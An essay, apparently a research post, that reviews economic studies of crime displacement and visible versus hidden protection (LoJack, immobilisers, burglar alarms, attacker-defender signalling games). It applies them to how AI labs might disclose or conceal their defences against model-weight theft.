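Ayres himself raised a different problem in *freakonomics of car theft* (2007). He recalls riding with police in New Haven as they tracked a car that the owner's cousin had "stolen" so that the owner could claim the insurance. The owner had bought the car used and did not know it had LoJack. Ayres concluded that LoJack probably does reduce the risk to the buyer's own car, because owners who know about the tracker won't fake a theft. He suggested testing this by comparing theft rates for cars with and without LoJack.

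He saw a second reason for insurers to offer bigger discounts. A customer who buys LoJack signals that she does not plan to steal her own car. This would complicate his test, because if honest people are more likely to buy LoJack, a lower theft rate among their cars would not prove that the tracker had stopped any fraud.

A drop in fraud by LoJack owners can explain only a small part of the estimated effect, even though fraud may be common. Cook and MacDonald note that police have at times recorded up to 20% more car thefts than a national survey of victims implies, which suggests that many reports are false. But at the average theft rate, three cars have a total of about 0.11 thefts a year. Even if all of those were fake and LoJack stopped every one, that would be about a tenth of the one theft that three trackers are estimated to prevent. The rest must come from cars without LoJack, or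 from something other than LoJack.

### What thieves knew, and how they could adapt

LoJack could deter thieves only if they knew that it was in use locally and that it led to arrests, though they did not need to know whether coverage was 2% or 3%. Active thieves could learn about both its use and the arrests because they steal often and may know others whom the police have caught. The study links theft to the presence of LoJack, but its theft figures do not show what thieves believed about it, including how common they thought it was.

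Thieves who know about a tracker can also look for ways around it. Readers of Schneier and Henry Farrell described thieves who left a stolen car in an alley for a few days and came back only if the police had not collected it. A thief who did this would lose any tracked car but avoid arrest, and 2% coverage would barely affect his profits. The readers added that police could respond by watching the parked car until he returned. These are anecdotes, but Graham Farrell describes a documented case of the same kind. When manufacturers began to stamp identifying numbers on car parts, thefts of marked cars were as much as 20% lower while the cars were new. The effect had apparently vanished by the time the cars were two years old, and government analysts thought that professional thieves had learned to remove the numbers.

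Another of Schneier's readers asked why hidden alarms had not already reduced hacking, since outsiders usually can't tell which companies have systems to detect intruders. Someone replied that hackers have almost no chance of arrest. An important question for AI labs is whether a government's hackers face any penalty comparable to a car thief's.

LoJack's wider benefit depended on thieves not knowing which cars had it. According to Cook and MacDonald, the company prohibited any visible sign that a car had the tracker. A prosecutor who commented on Ayres's post suggested that even a fake sticker would protect a car well, because thieves knew how effective LoJack was. Real stickers would have shown thieves which cars to avoid. Similarly, thieves could later work out which Ford models carried LoJack in a Mexican programme.

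## What happens when thieves can tell who is protected

In American cities, the LoJack car tracker reduced theft even for owners who had not bought it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars carried it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) studies a programme in Mexico, where thieves often could tell, because Ford installed LoJack in certain new models and its dealers advertised which ones. The cars had no sticker, but the publicity made the hidden tracker effectively visible, since a thief who recognised the model knew it had one.

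The programme began in the state of Jalisco in 2001 and expanded in 2002 to cover four states, which contain Mexico's two largest metropolitan areas. Buyers there got the tracker and a year of the recovery service free. Ford charged the same price for the car nationwide, so buyers had little reason to cross a state border to get a tracker or avoid one. This removes a common problem in studies of security, that people at high risk buy more of it. Ford's executives said they wanted to sell more cars, not reduce theft. Before the programme, the theft risk of the chosen models had followed a similar trend to that of other cars.

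### Four groups of cars

Mexican insurers keep a shared database of the thefts their customers report, with the model, year and state of each car. Gonzalez-Navarro combined the reports from 1999 to 2004 with sales figures to estimate the risk of theft for each model in each state. He divided the cars into four groups, according to whether the model was in the programme and whether the state was.

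| Cars | Thefts a year before the programme | Estimated change | Change in thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in the four LoJack states | 247 | −48% | 119 fewer |
| Other models in the four LoJack states | 3,873 | −8%, not statistically significant | 298 fewer |
| LoJack models sold without the tracker in other states | 42 | +52% | 22 more |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +5%, not statistically significant | 42 more |

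The insurers count a theft even if the police recover the car, so the 48% fall means that thieves took fewer of the protected cars.

Ayres and Levitt compared cities using a method economists call difference-in-differences, which exaggerates a policy's effect if thieves move to the places used for comparison. In Mexico, comparing the protected Fords with the same models in other states would have produced an estimate that LoJack cut theft by about 66%, because theft had risen by half in the comparison group. It would also have hidden the diversion that Gonzalez-Navarro wanted to measure.

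He therefore compared each group with its own past, allowing for the trend in theft in each state. With this approach, anything else that affected the same models at the same time would look like an effect of LoJack. As a check, he used states more than about 930 km away for comparison, assuming that the programme had no effect there. The estimated fall in theft of protected cars was then 43% instead of 48%, and the estimated rise for the same models elsewhere did not change.

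### Where the Mexican thieves went

Thieves took about 119 fewer protected cars a year and about 22 more of the same models in states without the programme. On these figures, 18% of the averted thefts moved to those states. This published estimate supersedes the one in the working paper, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), which had reported that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those averted.

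Only 18% of the thefts moved, but they fell on a small group of owners. Theft risk for the same models rose by 52% across the other states and by 156% in the nearest ones, within 320 km of the programme. There was no clear rise farther away. Modest diversion can therefore greatly increase the risk to the closest substitutes if there are few of them.

Gonzalez-Navarro thinks thieves kept stealing the same models because many of them supplied the market for parts. A chop shop with customers for Ford Windstar parts needs a Windstar, but it can use one stolen in the next state. A gang that wants a getaway car can use any model, so it would have had no reason to travel to another state for one.

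He found no clear shift to other models, but his data could easily have missed one. Before the programme, thieves stole 3,873 cars of other models a year in the four states. If all 119 averted thefts had moved to those models, the total would have risen by only 3%, which is well within the margin of error of about 460 thefts either way. The main results also leave out older versions of the advertised Ford models in the four states. These had no tracker and were the closest substitutes, although thieves may have mistaken them for protected cars. The 18% is best read as the measured diversion to the same models in other states. Total diversion could be higher, or it could be lower if LoJack led to the arrest of thieves who also stole other models.

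There is little sign that thieves switched to other crimes. Convictions for kidnapping and drug offences changed little in the four states. Convictions for theft in general rose by about 10%, which could reflect diversion, more arrests of car thieves, or chance.

After the free year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the recovery service, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't tell who had paid, so LoJack was again a hidden precaution among the advertised models, and owners who let the service lapse could share the protection of those who kept it. The tracker reduced theft by 51% in a car's first year and by 44% in its second, so the loss of many subscribers made little difference. Thieves may not have known that the service could lapse, and so still believed that nearly all of these cars had working trackers. Or they may have known and been deterred by a 60% chance of a working tracker.

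Gonzalez-Navarro found that the programme had not increased the models' market share, and Ford ended it in 2006 to cut costs. LoJack then offered the same tracker to any car owner, as it did in the United States. Gonzalez-Navarro expected this to lower theft for everyone, including owners without one, because thieves could no longer identify the protected cars by their model.

### Protecting new cars or protecting every car

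Thieves can also tell which cars are protected when only new cars come with a security device. An early example is the steering-column lock, which is built into the car and stops the wheel from turning without the key. Mayhew, Clarke and Hough (1980) used a London sample in *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft* to ask whether such measures reduce crime or merely change its pattern.

British manufacturers agreed to put the lock in new models from 1970 and in all new cars from 1971, but older cars did not get it. West Germany required it on new cars and motorcycles from July 1961 and, by mid-1962, on those already on the road.

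When new cars in Britain were fitted with steering column locks, thieves turned to older cars. Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, reports that new cars made up 20.9% of stolen vehicles in the Home Office's sample in 1969 but only 5.1% in 1973. Over the same period, the risk to older cars nearly doubled, and total vehicle thefts rose by 42% nationally. The locks worked, but in 1973 only 37% of London's cars had them, so a thief could easily find a car without one. The figures don't show what share of thefts moved to older cars, because nobody knows how much car theft would have risen without the locks.

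Total motor vehicle thefts in West Germany were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960. A 1976 Home Office study had put the fall in car theft at 63%, but Webb explains that this was an error, because the German figures for 1960 included motorcycles and those for 1963 did not. The immediate effect on cars alone is therefore unknown, but theft of cars and other four-wheeled vehicles, relative to the number on the road, kept falling into the late 1970s.

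German thieves still had an alternative, because the law exempted mopeds with a top speed below 25 km/h. By 1980, mopeds and motorcycles accounted for 70% of all vehicle thefts. Thieves may have switched from cars, or the locks may have worked badly on motorcycles, since handlebars make it easier to force a lock and a thief can lift the front wheel and push the machine away.

Theft of mopeds and motorcycles fell sharply in the 1980s, after Germany introduced a helmet law. A thief without a helmet would now have attracted attention. Webb found no sign that car theft then rose again, as it should have if thieves simply moved to the next easiest target. He cites the criminologists Clarke and Harris, who suggested that protecting every car within a short time had destroyed a culture of car theft among young people. Few of the new generation of thieves may have learned how to steal a car.

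Britain's locks became more useful as old cars left the road. During the 1980s, the rate of vehicle theft rose only from 169 to 204 per 10,000 vehicles, while the rate of theft from vehicles more than doubled, from 154 to 319. Some thieves may have switched from stealing cars to stealing their contents, but Webb also points to the spread of car stereos and to victims reporting more of these thefts. A growing share of stolen cars were never recovered, which suggests that the locks discouraged joyriders more than professionals.

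### The engine immobiliser

The European Union repeated the British approach in 1998, when it made electronic immobilisers compulsory in new cars. An immobiliser prevents a thief from starting the engine by connecting the wires. Dutch data record theft by model and age, so they measure diversion better than the steering-lock figures do.

Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, followed 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. Manufacturers made immobilizers standard in different models in different years, so the researchers could separate the device's effect from the general trend in theft and from the effect of a car's age. To measure diversion, they compared theft rates for cars without the device before and after protected versions of the same model came on sale. They estimated that a little under a third of the drop in risk for protected cars had shifted to older, unprotected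 ones, with a margin of error that ran from almost no diversion to about twice that much.

*The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), the final version of the study, reports that the device reduced car theft by 40% after accounting for thefts diverted to older cars. Preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros. The working paper cites an estimate that a vehicle theft costs society about 6,600 euros, so the rule was worthwhile even though some owners of older cars were worse off.

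A passer-by can't see an immobiliser or a LoJack, but a thief who knew even roughly when the immobiliser rule came in could tell which cars to try. Dutch number plates show roughly how old a car is, and a change of model can also give its age away. The Peugeot 205, for example, never had an immobiliser as standard, and its replacement, the 206, went on sale in 1998.

Thieves stole the last cars built without immobilisers less often than slightly older cars. These last cars looked almost the same as the first ones built with immobilisers, so thieves may have avoided them because they could not tell the two apart. Van Ours and Vollaard offer this only as a possibility, because they had no earlier theft rates for those cars. If they are right, immobilisers diverted thieves to cars that were obviously old and deterred them from any car that might have had one.

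The immobiliser's estimated effect on theft was about twice as large for cheap cars as for more expensive ones. For executive models, which had the highest theft rates, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Police investigators thought the device mainly stopped people who wanted an easy car to steal for a joyride or a lift home. Professionals could steal the key or take the car away on a truck, and after about ten years some learned to reprogram the car's electronics. When a target attracts skilled thieves, a precaution that greatly reduces average theft may therefore do little to protect the most valuable items.

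Australia made immobilisers compulsory in new cars in July 2001, with similar results. *New Car Security and Shifting Vehicle Theft Patterns in Australia* (Kriven and Ziersch, 2007) found that thefts of new cars fell and theft shifted towards older models without the device. A Home Office report by Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, *Reducing criminal opportunity*, compared countries where immobilisers spread at different speeds. According to a summary by Russell Webster, the device had little effect on total theft at first, because thieves switched to unprotected older cars, but theft dropped sharply once most cars had it.

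The example of two houses and one thief has the same pattern. The thief went next door when only one house had a visible device, and was stopped once both did. With millions of cars the change is gradual, but each protected car that replaces an unprotected one leaves diverted thieves with fewer targets. Diversion is therefore likely to be worst while protection is spreading, and a rule that covers every target quickly, like the German one, shortens that period.

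### Stronger doors and advertised alarms

Since January 1999, the Netherlands has also required builders to use burglary-resistant doors, windows and locks in new homes to get a building permit. Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in *Does Regulation of Built-In Security Reduce Crime?*, compared homes completed shortly before and after the rule took effect, using surveys of nearly 10,000 households. After adjusting for differences in residents, homes and neighbourhoods, they found that the rule cut burglary by 26%, from about 1.1% of homes a year to 0.8%.

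Burglars do not seem to have avoided these homes. Over two years, 4.3% of households in the older group and 4.1% in the newer group reported a burglary or an attempt, a difference that could be due to chance. But more of the attempts on these homes failed. Vollaard and van Ours infer that some burglars could not see the protection, or did not realise how good it was, until they tried to get in. To that extent, the doors and windows worked like a hidden device thieves had not heard of, which makes attempts fail but does not send thieves elsewhere beforehand.

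Vollaard and van Ours also looked for diversion, using survey answers from more than 57,000 households in older homes. If burglars had moved on from the new homes, older homes should have had more burglaries where many of the homes around them were new. The researchers found no clear sign of this, either within neighbourhoods or across whole municipalities. Outside city limits, older homes close to new ones even had fewer burglaries. Bicycle theft and theft from cars were not clearly higher around the new homes either.

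This is weaker evidence against diversion than it sounds. If one home in ten in a municipality were new, and every burglary the rule prevented there moved to an older home in the same municipality, each older home's risk over two years would rise by only about 0.06 percentage points. The study's margin of error for such a municipality was about five times that, so the study could not have distinguished complete diversion from none.

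Whether the rule was worth its cost depends on how much burglary it diverted to other homes. Vollaard and van Ours put the cost at 430 euros per home and the benefit, before counting any diversion, at 460 euros over the life of the building. If 7% of the prevented burglaries had been replaced by equally costly ones elsewhere, the gain would have disappeared. One reason to expect little diversion to the house next door is that Dutch builders put up about 95% of homes in batches of 20 or more, so immediate neighbours usually had the same doors and windows.

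Burglar alarms are a clearer case of visible protection, because owners often advertise them with a sign or sticker. In her American study, Collett-Schmitt found that burglary rates fell only slightly as more homes got alarms. She interprets this as deterrence partly offset by diversion. This assumes that alarms deter burglars, but Vollaard and van Ours knew of no study that had shown alarms to reduce burglary after accounting for who buys them. Most studies find more burglary in homes with alarms, probably because people at greater risk install them. If alarms do little, that could explain the slight fall in burglary without any diversion.

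Collett-Schmitt also looked for diversion in the discounts that insurance companies give for alarms. An alarm makes its owner less likely to file a claim, but it may send the burglar to another of the company's customers who has no alarm. A company with many customers who lack alarms would bear more of this cost, so it has less reason to offer a large discount. LoJack gives insurers the opposite incentive, because one customer's tracker also protects other customers, and a large company has more of them.

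In a separate analysis, she used insurance data to estimate how much more likely a home without an alarm is to be burgled when some other homes have alarms than when none do. With both methods, she found that alarms diverted burglaries to homes without them. The methods are less direct than counting burglaries, because they rely on insurers and customers responding to the risk as the model assumes. Despite the diversion, she thinks alarms probably benefit society on balance.

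### How often diversion happens

Criminologists have reviewed many evaluations of crime prevention to see whether crime moved elsewhere. Van Ours and Vollaard cite a 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers to support the view that diversion, where it happens at all, is often limited and leaves a clear net benefit. Gonzalez-Navarro cites a 1994 review by Hesseling in remarking that evidence of crime moving from place to place had been hard to find.

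One reason diversion is incomplete is that thieves tend to repeat a method they know, and switching takes time and effort. Someone who has learned to hot-wire cars may not know how to steal keys from a house, or may not want to take the risk. Some thieves will look for another target of the same kind, and others will steal less.

But reviews may underestimate diversion. A fall in crime is concentrated on the protected targets, while the diverted crimes may be spread over a much larger group, which makes them easier to miss. In Mexico, the 22 extra thefts would have raised the total for all models outside the four states by less than 3%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Gonzalez-Navarro could detect them because he looked separately at the models that thieves were most likely to want instead. An evaluation that looks only at total crime in the surrounding area could easily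 miss the diversion.

The measured shares, 18% in the Mexican study and a little under a third in the Dutch immobiliser study, also come from markets with many thieves and many thousands of targets. They do not predict what share of attacks would move between AI labs, which depends on how well one lab's model can substitute for another's. But the Mexican result is a reason not to dismiss a small share, because owners of unprotected Fords in the nearest states bore all of the diverted risk. Similarly, if an attacker would accept only one or two other models, the labs that own them would bear all of the risk diverted to them.

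## What attackers infer from a defence they can see

Ford's advertising in Mexico made a hidden tracker effectively visible. A car's owner can do the same on a smaller scale, as in Shavell's example of a driver who puts a decal on the window to show that the car has an alarm. A thief still can't see the alarm, but he may choose another car because of the decal. Whether a precaution is visible or hidden therefore depends partly on the owner's choice, and also on how hard thieves look.

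### Which security claims thieves can believe

A car alarm decal deters thieves only if they trust it. In a footnote, Shavell says that the decal must show the alarm's brand name, and that thieves must know that only people with that alarm can get one. If anyone can get decals, drivers without alarms will use them too, and decals will soon stop being a reliable sign of an alarm.

A thief with a free choice will prefer a car without a decal even if some decals are fake, as long as others are genuine and no car without a decal has an alarm. That gives every driver without a decal a reason to get one. Once every car has a decal, a thief can't tell which cars have alarms, and the alarms are hidden precautions again.

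In the earlier example of two houses and one thief, the thief gave up if he thought more than a third of houses had the device. With the same odds, he would give up in a town full of decals if he thought more than a third were genuine. But an owner who can divert thieves with a decal has less reason to buy the alarm, so the genuine share may fall well below a third.

A security claim is credible when it is much harder to make falsely than truthfully. A thief can see iron bars, so they need no further proof. An alarm company can make its decal credible by supplying it only to customers. A lab can claim in a press release that it meets RAND's SL3 security level about as easily when the claim is false as when it is true, unless customers or courts would punish a lie. A statement from an outside assessor who has examined the lab's systems and sometimes fails labs is closer to Shavell's restricted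 decal.

### When protection attracts thieves

A believable sign of protection can also suggest that there is something worth protecting. *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information* (Baumann and Friehe, 2012) analyses the case where thieves can see a house's protection but not its contents. A 2013 revision gives the example of a large new development where the houses look much alike from outside. A camera on one house makes it harder to burgle, but also suggests that it contains valuables.

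In one model of burglary, every owner can buy visible protection at the same price, but only those with enough to lose do, so burglars expect protected houses to contain more. The number of burglars is fixed, and each chooses whether to look for protected or unprotected houses. The more burglars choose one group, the fewer opportunities each finds there, so they spread out until both groups are equally profitable.

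Let E₁ be the average value of the contents of protected houses and E₀ the average for unprotected ones. Let s₁ and s₀ be the shares of those contents that a burglar can expect to take. Protected houses attract more burglars per house than unprotected ones when

s₁E₁ > s₀E₀.

Suppose a burglar expects to take 50% of what an unprotected house contains and 20% of what a house protected by visible cameras contains. Protection then attracts burglars only if protected houses contain, on average, more than two and a half times as much. If unprotected houses contain $2,000, a burglar expects to take $1,000 from each. If protected houses contain $4,000, he expects only $800 from each, so more burglars would choose the unprotected ones. If protected houses contain $8,000, he expects $1,600, and burglars could use the cameras to find the best targets.

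In Baumann and Friehe's model, when burglars can see what every house contains, owners buy too much visible protection because they ignore the burglars they divert to other houses. When burglars have to guess, visible protection can attract them by suggesting that a house is worth robbing. If this attraction is strong enough, owners buy too little protection. An owner who buys it joins a heavily targeted group of protected houses and draws some burglars away from the others in the group, but gains nothing from helping them. Baumann and Friehe therefore warn against assuming that governments should tax visible security, and suggest that it may sometimes need a subsidy.

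The evidence that protection attracts burglars is indirect. Baumann and Friehe cite an American survey in which households with incomes between $15,000 and $25,000 suffered 32.8 burglaries per thousand households, compared with 16.7 for those with incomes of $75,000 or more. Richer households buy more protection, so the difference could mean that protection repels burglars. Baumann and Friehe point out that more burglars could instead be trying the protected houses and failing. If protection cuts a burglar's chance of success from 50% to 20%, protected houses could face twice as many attempts and still suffer fewer successful burglaries.

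In an extension of the model, people become burglars if burglary pays better than legal work. Extra protection may then reduce the number of burglars, as in Shavell's analysis, but it could increase the number if attraction is strong.

Outsiders can judge a released AI model by using it, so a lab's security adds little to what they know about that model's value. They know much less about unreleased models. If a lab suddenly tightens its security, outsiders may suspect that it has something new to protect, especially if its published policy requires stronger security for more capable models. As with houses, this makes an attack more likely only if the new security raises the model's apparent value by a larger factor than it reduces the chance of a successful theft.

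### Why owners may not keep their defences hidden

If hidden protection benefits everyone, we might expect owners to keep theirs hidden. *Hide or Show?* (Baumann, Denter and Friehe, 2019) examines whether they would. In its model, owners know whether their property has a high or low value, and they choose whether thieves can observe their defences. The thief doesn't know the property's value, and knows the level of defence only if the owner reveals it.

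They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which owners make their defences visible. In an equilibrium, nobody would gain by acting differently, given how the others act and what thieves can reasonably infer. An equilibrium in which both kinds of owner hide their defences exists only under restrictive conditions.

Secrecy might break down. If all owners hide their defences, a thief has to treat each house as average. An owner with little worth stealing might then do better by showing a weak defence, because a thief would reason that a rich owner wouldn't risk guarding so much so poorly. Once the poorer owners have shown their defences, thieves know that the others are rich, and those owners may as well show how strong their defences are.

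LoJack avoided this problem because the company banned visible signs, which made it hard for owners to advertise the tracker. AI labs have no supplier that could impose such a rule on all of them, so they may need an agreement to keep their security secret if secrecy would benefit the industry. The theorem does not show how often owners would reveal their defences, since hiding can also be an equilibrium under some conditions. In an earlier version from 2013, Baumann and colleagues also concluded that society does better when thieves don't know what each property is worth.

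### When thieves pay to compare victims

The models above assume that thieves can see visible protection at no cost, but *Property Crime*, by Mongrain and van Ypersele, assumes that seeing it is costly. Every burglar finds one possible target, and he can raise his chance of finding a second by spending more on searching. If he finds two, he compares their contents and protection, then robs the better one.

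Owners in this model buy protection only to make their houses less attractive to burglars than their neighbours' houses, so if no burglar compared houses, nobody would buy any. When burglars compare, even identical neighbours end up with different amounts of protection, because if they all spent the same amount, each could gain by spending slightly more. Some owners spend almost nothing, while others spend up to a maximum that rises with the number of burglars who compare.

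Burglars' searching leads owners to buy protection, and the resulting differences between houses give burglars more reason to search. Suppose breaking into a house takes anywhere from 0 to 30 units of effort, with every amount equally likely. A house picked at random takes 15 units on average, and the easier of two takes 10, so finding a second house saves a burglar 5. If more burglars start comparing houses and owners respond by spreading their protection from 0 to 60, the averages rise to 30 and 20, and finding a second house saves 10.

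Burglars search more where houses contain more valuables, and usually also where wealth varies more, since a second house might be much richer. *Property crime and private protection allocation within cities* (Decreuse, Mongrain and van Ypersele, 2022), the published version of this work, compares this theory with Canadian survey data. About 3.4% of households had a break-in each year. The rate was 35% higher in neighbourhoods below the median income than in those above, but within neighbourhoods of similar income, richer households had more break-ins. Households above the median income were also about 30 to 35% more likely to have an alarm.

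The theory can produce this pattern, because burglars prefer the richer house on a street but may avoid a rich neighbourhood that is heavily protected. This support is modest, since Decreuse and colleagues illustrated the match with a version of the model whose numbers broadly reproduce the survey. Poorer neighbourhoods may also have more burglaries because more burglars live near them, although the researchers argue that this would be consistent with their theory.

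#### Attackers with a large reconnaissance budget

The larger the prize, the more an attacker should be willing to pay to find out who is well defended. In the two-house example, a thief who knows that one house has a hidden device, but not which, would lose 5 on average by attacking. If he could find out which house had it, he would attack the other and gain 10, so he would pay up to 10 for the information. If it cost less than that, the hidden device would divert him to the other house, as a visible one would, rather than deter him from attacking at all.

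Now suppose each prize is worth 1,000 to him. Without the information, he would attack at random and gain 310 on average. With it, he would gain 460, so the information is worth 150, or 15 times as much as before.

This reasoning extends Mongrain and van Ypersele's argument about burglars to intelligence services. A state that wants a leading model may have the resources to probe several labs' networks, study their suppliers and recruit their staff before choosing a target. It may find defences hidden from criminals, so those defences may divert it to another lab even if no lab announces anything. It may also learn little from a public announcement that it could not have found out itself. The announcement could matter more to a criminal group that lacks the resources to investigate every lab.

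An attacker who is sure what defences a lab has built gains nothing by spending resources to check, so he may not look even if he could. The lab, expecting no check, then has less reason to build defences for him to see. Game theorists since Bagwell (1995) have studied whether this destroys the advantage of committing first. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, shows that the first mover can keep the whole advantage when the second mover chooses how much to spend on observing accurately. So a lab may be able to influence an attacker by building strong defences even if observing them takes considerable resources.

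### One defender of many sites, or many separate owners

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers used similar models to study how a government should protect possible terrorist targets. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes a defender who divides resources among several sites and an attacker who sees how they were divided, then attacks one site. The defender doesn't know exactly how much the attacker values each site. Protecting one site makes an attack on another more likely, so a defender responsible for all of them has to take that added risk into account.

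As a simplified example, suppose the defender would lose 100 from a successful attack on site A and 1,000 from one on site B. The attacker wants both equally and will attack one of them. An attack has a 50% chance of success at an unprotected site and a 20% chance at a protected one.

| Protection | Where he attacks | Expected loss at A | Expected loss at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either, at random | 25 | 250 | 275 |
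| A only, in public | B | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| A only, in secret | Either, at random | 10 | 250 | 260 |
| B only, in secret | Either, at random | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| B only, in public | A | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A single defender of both sites would not publicly protect A alone, even if the protection were free, because doing so would raise the total expected loss from 275 to 500. Bier describes this as a site being "too secure". But someone who owned only A would pay up to 25 for the protection and ignore the extra loss of 250 at B.

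B's owner would respond by adding protection, and A's owner might then add more. Bier calls the result a "security race" and finds that separate owners generally spend more in total than a single defender would. The gap can become enormous when there are very many equally attractive sites. With enough sites, a single defender would protect none of them because each is so unlikely to be attacked, while separate owners might all keep spending because each still wants the attacker to choose someone else.

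A government does not always act as a single defender. Bier notes that an agency responsible for aviation may ignore the risk it shifts to other kinds of transport, and that safer public mail may have shifted some risk to private carriers such as Federal Express. Conversely, a private insurer that covers many buildings may consider how protecting one diverts attacks to others. Terrorism insurance gives building owners less reason to protect themselves. Bier suggests that this effect, usually considered a drawback, could be an advantage if the owners would otherwise have spent too much on diverting attackers to each other.

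#### Why a single defender usually publishes

Bier concludes that a single defender should generally make its defences public. It can choose the same defences it would have chosen in secret, and by announcing them it can also steer the attacker towards a less damaging target, or deter him from attacking at all if he has a better alternative. In the table, publicising B's protection reduces the total expected loss from 125 to 50.

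Publicity helps only if the defender has protected the right site. If the defender has mistakenly protected site A, publicity raises the expected loss from 260 to 500. Bier says that a defender who has allocated resources badly may prefer secrecy.

This argument for publicity does not apply directly to AI labs, because they have separate owners. A lab that announces strong security may steer an attacker away, but it has no particular reason to care whether he goes to a rival with a more dangerous model. A government concerned about all the labs would care, and might want one lab to publicise its security and another to stay quiet. Bier's pessimistic result about very large numbers of targets is less relevant, because only a few labs have models worth a major operation, and defence is most worthwhile in her model when valuable targets are few.

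### When secrecy and deception pay

Bier's case for publicity assumes that a defender can add protection in small amounts and that the first dollar spent helps the most. Air marshals, the armed guards who travel on some flights, are an exception because a flight either has one or doesn't. If a government that can't afford marshals for every flight revealed which flights had them, attackers would choose the others, so it does better to keep the assignments secret. LoJack also relies on thieves not knowing which cars have it, though many separate owners decide whether to install it.

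She also assumes that attackers know what each target is worth to them and don't prefer a target because it is well defended. A hacker searching a company's network may not know which machine holds the secrets, so a decoy can waste his time. And some hackers attack well-defended systems for the prestige, so announcing strong security could attract them even if it revealed nothing about what was inside.

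*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) studies defenders who can tell the truth about their defences, say nothing or lie. In one set of two-period examples, the defender is either weak or strong, and the attacker initially thinks there is a 90% chance that it is weak. Telling the truth costs the defender nothing, staying silent costs 1 and lying costs 2. A successful attack is worth 20 to the attacker.

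| Cost of attacking | What the defenders do in the first period | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both tell the truth | Attacks in both periods |
| 4 | The strong one stays silent; the weak one tells the truth | Attacks either one at first, then leaves the strong one alone |
| 6 | The strong one stays silent; the weak one does so a third of the time | Attacks a silent defender 85% of the time in the first period |
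| 8 | Both tell the truth | Never attacks |

Secrecy is useful only when an attack takes a moderate amount of resources, because only then can the attacker's beliefs about the defender change his decision. If an attack takes very few resources, he attacks whatever he hears, and if it takes enough, he stays away regardless.

An attacker can learn from silence here because strong and weak defenders use it differently. When attacking costs 4, only the strong defender stays silent, so an attacker who sees silence knows the defender is strong. When attacking costs 6, the weak defender sometimes stays silent too, so the attacker can't be sure. Zhuang and colleagues also found cases in which a less valuable target stayed silent to distinguish itself from a more valuable one. In other cases, a defender that found a strong short-term defence too expensive falsely claimed to have it. This lie could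 work twice, or only once if the attacker discovered the truth after the first period.

These are numerical examples, not general laws. Where several equilibria were possible, the researchers kept those with the highest combined payoff to attacker and defenders, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic for adversaries. But the intermediate range makes sense for labs too, because neither secrecy nor a false claim will deter a state that is determined to attack every lab, and there is no need to mislead an amateur who could never succeed.

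A defender can also reveal its weaknesses by how it distributes its protection. Zhuang and colleagues describe a 2007 model by Powell in which a defender knows which of its sites are most vulnerable and the attacker does not. If the defender put extra guards at the weak sites, the attacker could work out which sites were weak. In the equilibrium Powell found, the defender ignores differences in vulnerability when it allocates its defences, so the attacker learns nothing from the allocation. As a result, the most vulnerable sites don't get the extra protection they need.

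A lab could use the same idea to avoid revealing when it has a valuable new model. It could tighten security on a fixed schedule, or apply the same measures to ordinary and exceptional models, so that outsiders couldn't link a change in security to a breakthrough. The lab would have to pay for some protection before it was necessary.

### What armed forces reveal and conceal

Armed forces face a similar choice about their weapons. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, argues that the United States should deliberately reveal some military capabilities and conceal others, instead of leaving the decision to habit and classification rules. An enemy who doesn't know about a weapon can't prepare for it, but he can't be deterred by it either, and he may start a war because he underestimates his opponent.

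Mahnken proposes that a state deciding whether to reveal a capability ask how much a competitor would care about it and how the competitor's bureaucracy would react. The state should also ask how quickly the competitor could counter it, how much effort that would take, and how soon the state itself could take the next step. Secrecy is most useful for what he calls "perishable" capabilities, whose advantage in war depends on surprise. Revealing a capability makes more sense if it would worry a competitor and be slow and expensive to counter.

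A lab could similarly sort its defences by whether they still work once an attacker knows about them. A strict limit on how fast data can leave a data centre still slows down a thief who knows about it. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so knowing about the limit might even persuade him not to try. A decoy stops working once a thief knows its location, because he can avoid that machine.

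Some of Mahnken's suggestions are closer to bluffing. A state could reveal one weapon already in service so that competitors wonder what else it has. It could show off an obsolete project to make them waste money on a response, or hint at a breakthrough that doesn't exist. A lab might likewise publish the design of a decoy it no longer uses. It would lose little by doing so, and could make attackers suspicious of ordinary files.

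Mahnken cautions that selective disclosure requires good intelligence about the competitor, channels the competitor finds credible and coordination among many officials. A lab acting alone is unlikely to know how a foreign intelligence service would react to a disclosure. A defence department can weigh the effect of a disclosure on all its forces, but a lab's disclosure may also affect rivals that use similar defences. If a lab describes how its decoys work, attackers may become more wary of every lab, but they may also learn to recognise a rival's decoys.

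## Hidden defences inside a lab and what discovery costs an attacker

An attacker can find out about some of a lab's defences before breaking in, and about others only once he is inside. He can see a guarded gate from the street, and he might learn from an announcement or an employee that two people must approve any access to a model's weights. He is unlikely to learn beforehand which file is a decoy, because few of the lab's own staff need to know.

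| Defence | How an outsider could learn of it | What the knowledge is worth to him |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded buildings, login requirements | By looking, or by trying to get in | He can compare labs and pick the easiest |
| Limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights | From an announcement or from staff | He can plan for them, but they still slow him down |
| Monitoring rules, decoys, insider-threat work | He may hear that a lab has them, but not where they are or what sets them off | Little, unless he also learns the details and can avoid them |

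Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy. The October 2024 entry describes security measures that the company had or was planning, including approval by several people for access to weights, a programme for reporting insider risks, searches of its buildings for intruders, and decoys. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had a two-person rule for access to weights and a preliminary limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A model's file is so large that a thief has to send out an unusual amount of data, which the company can notice and block. Anthropic hopes eventually to tighten the limit until copying a model undetected would be very difficult, even for someone who already controlled much of its network.

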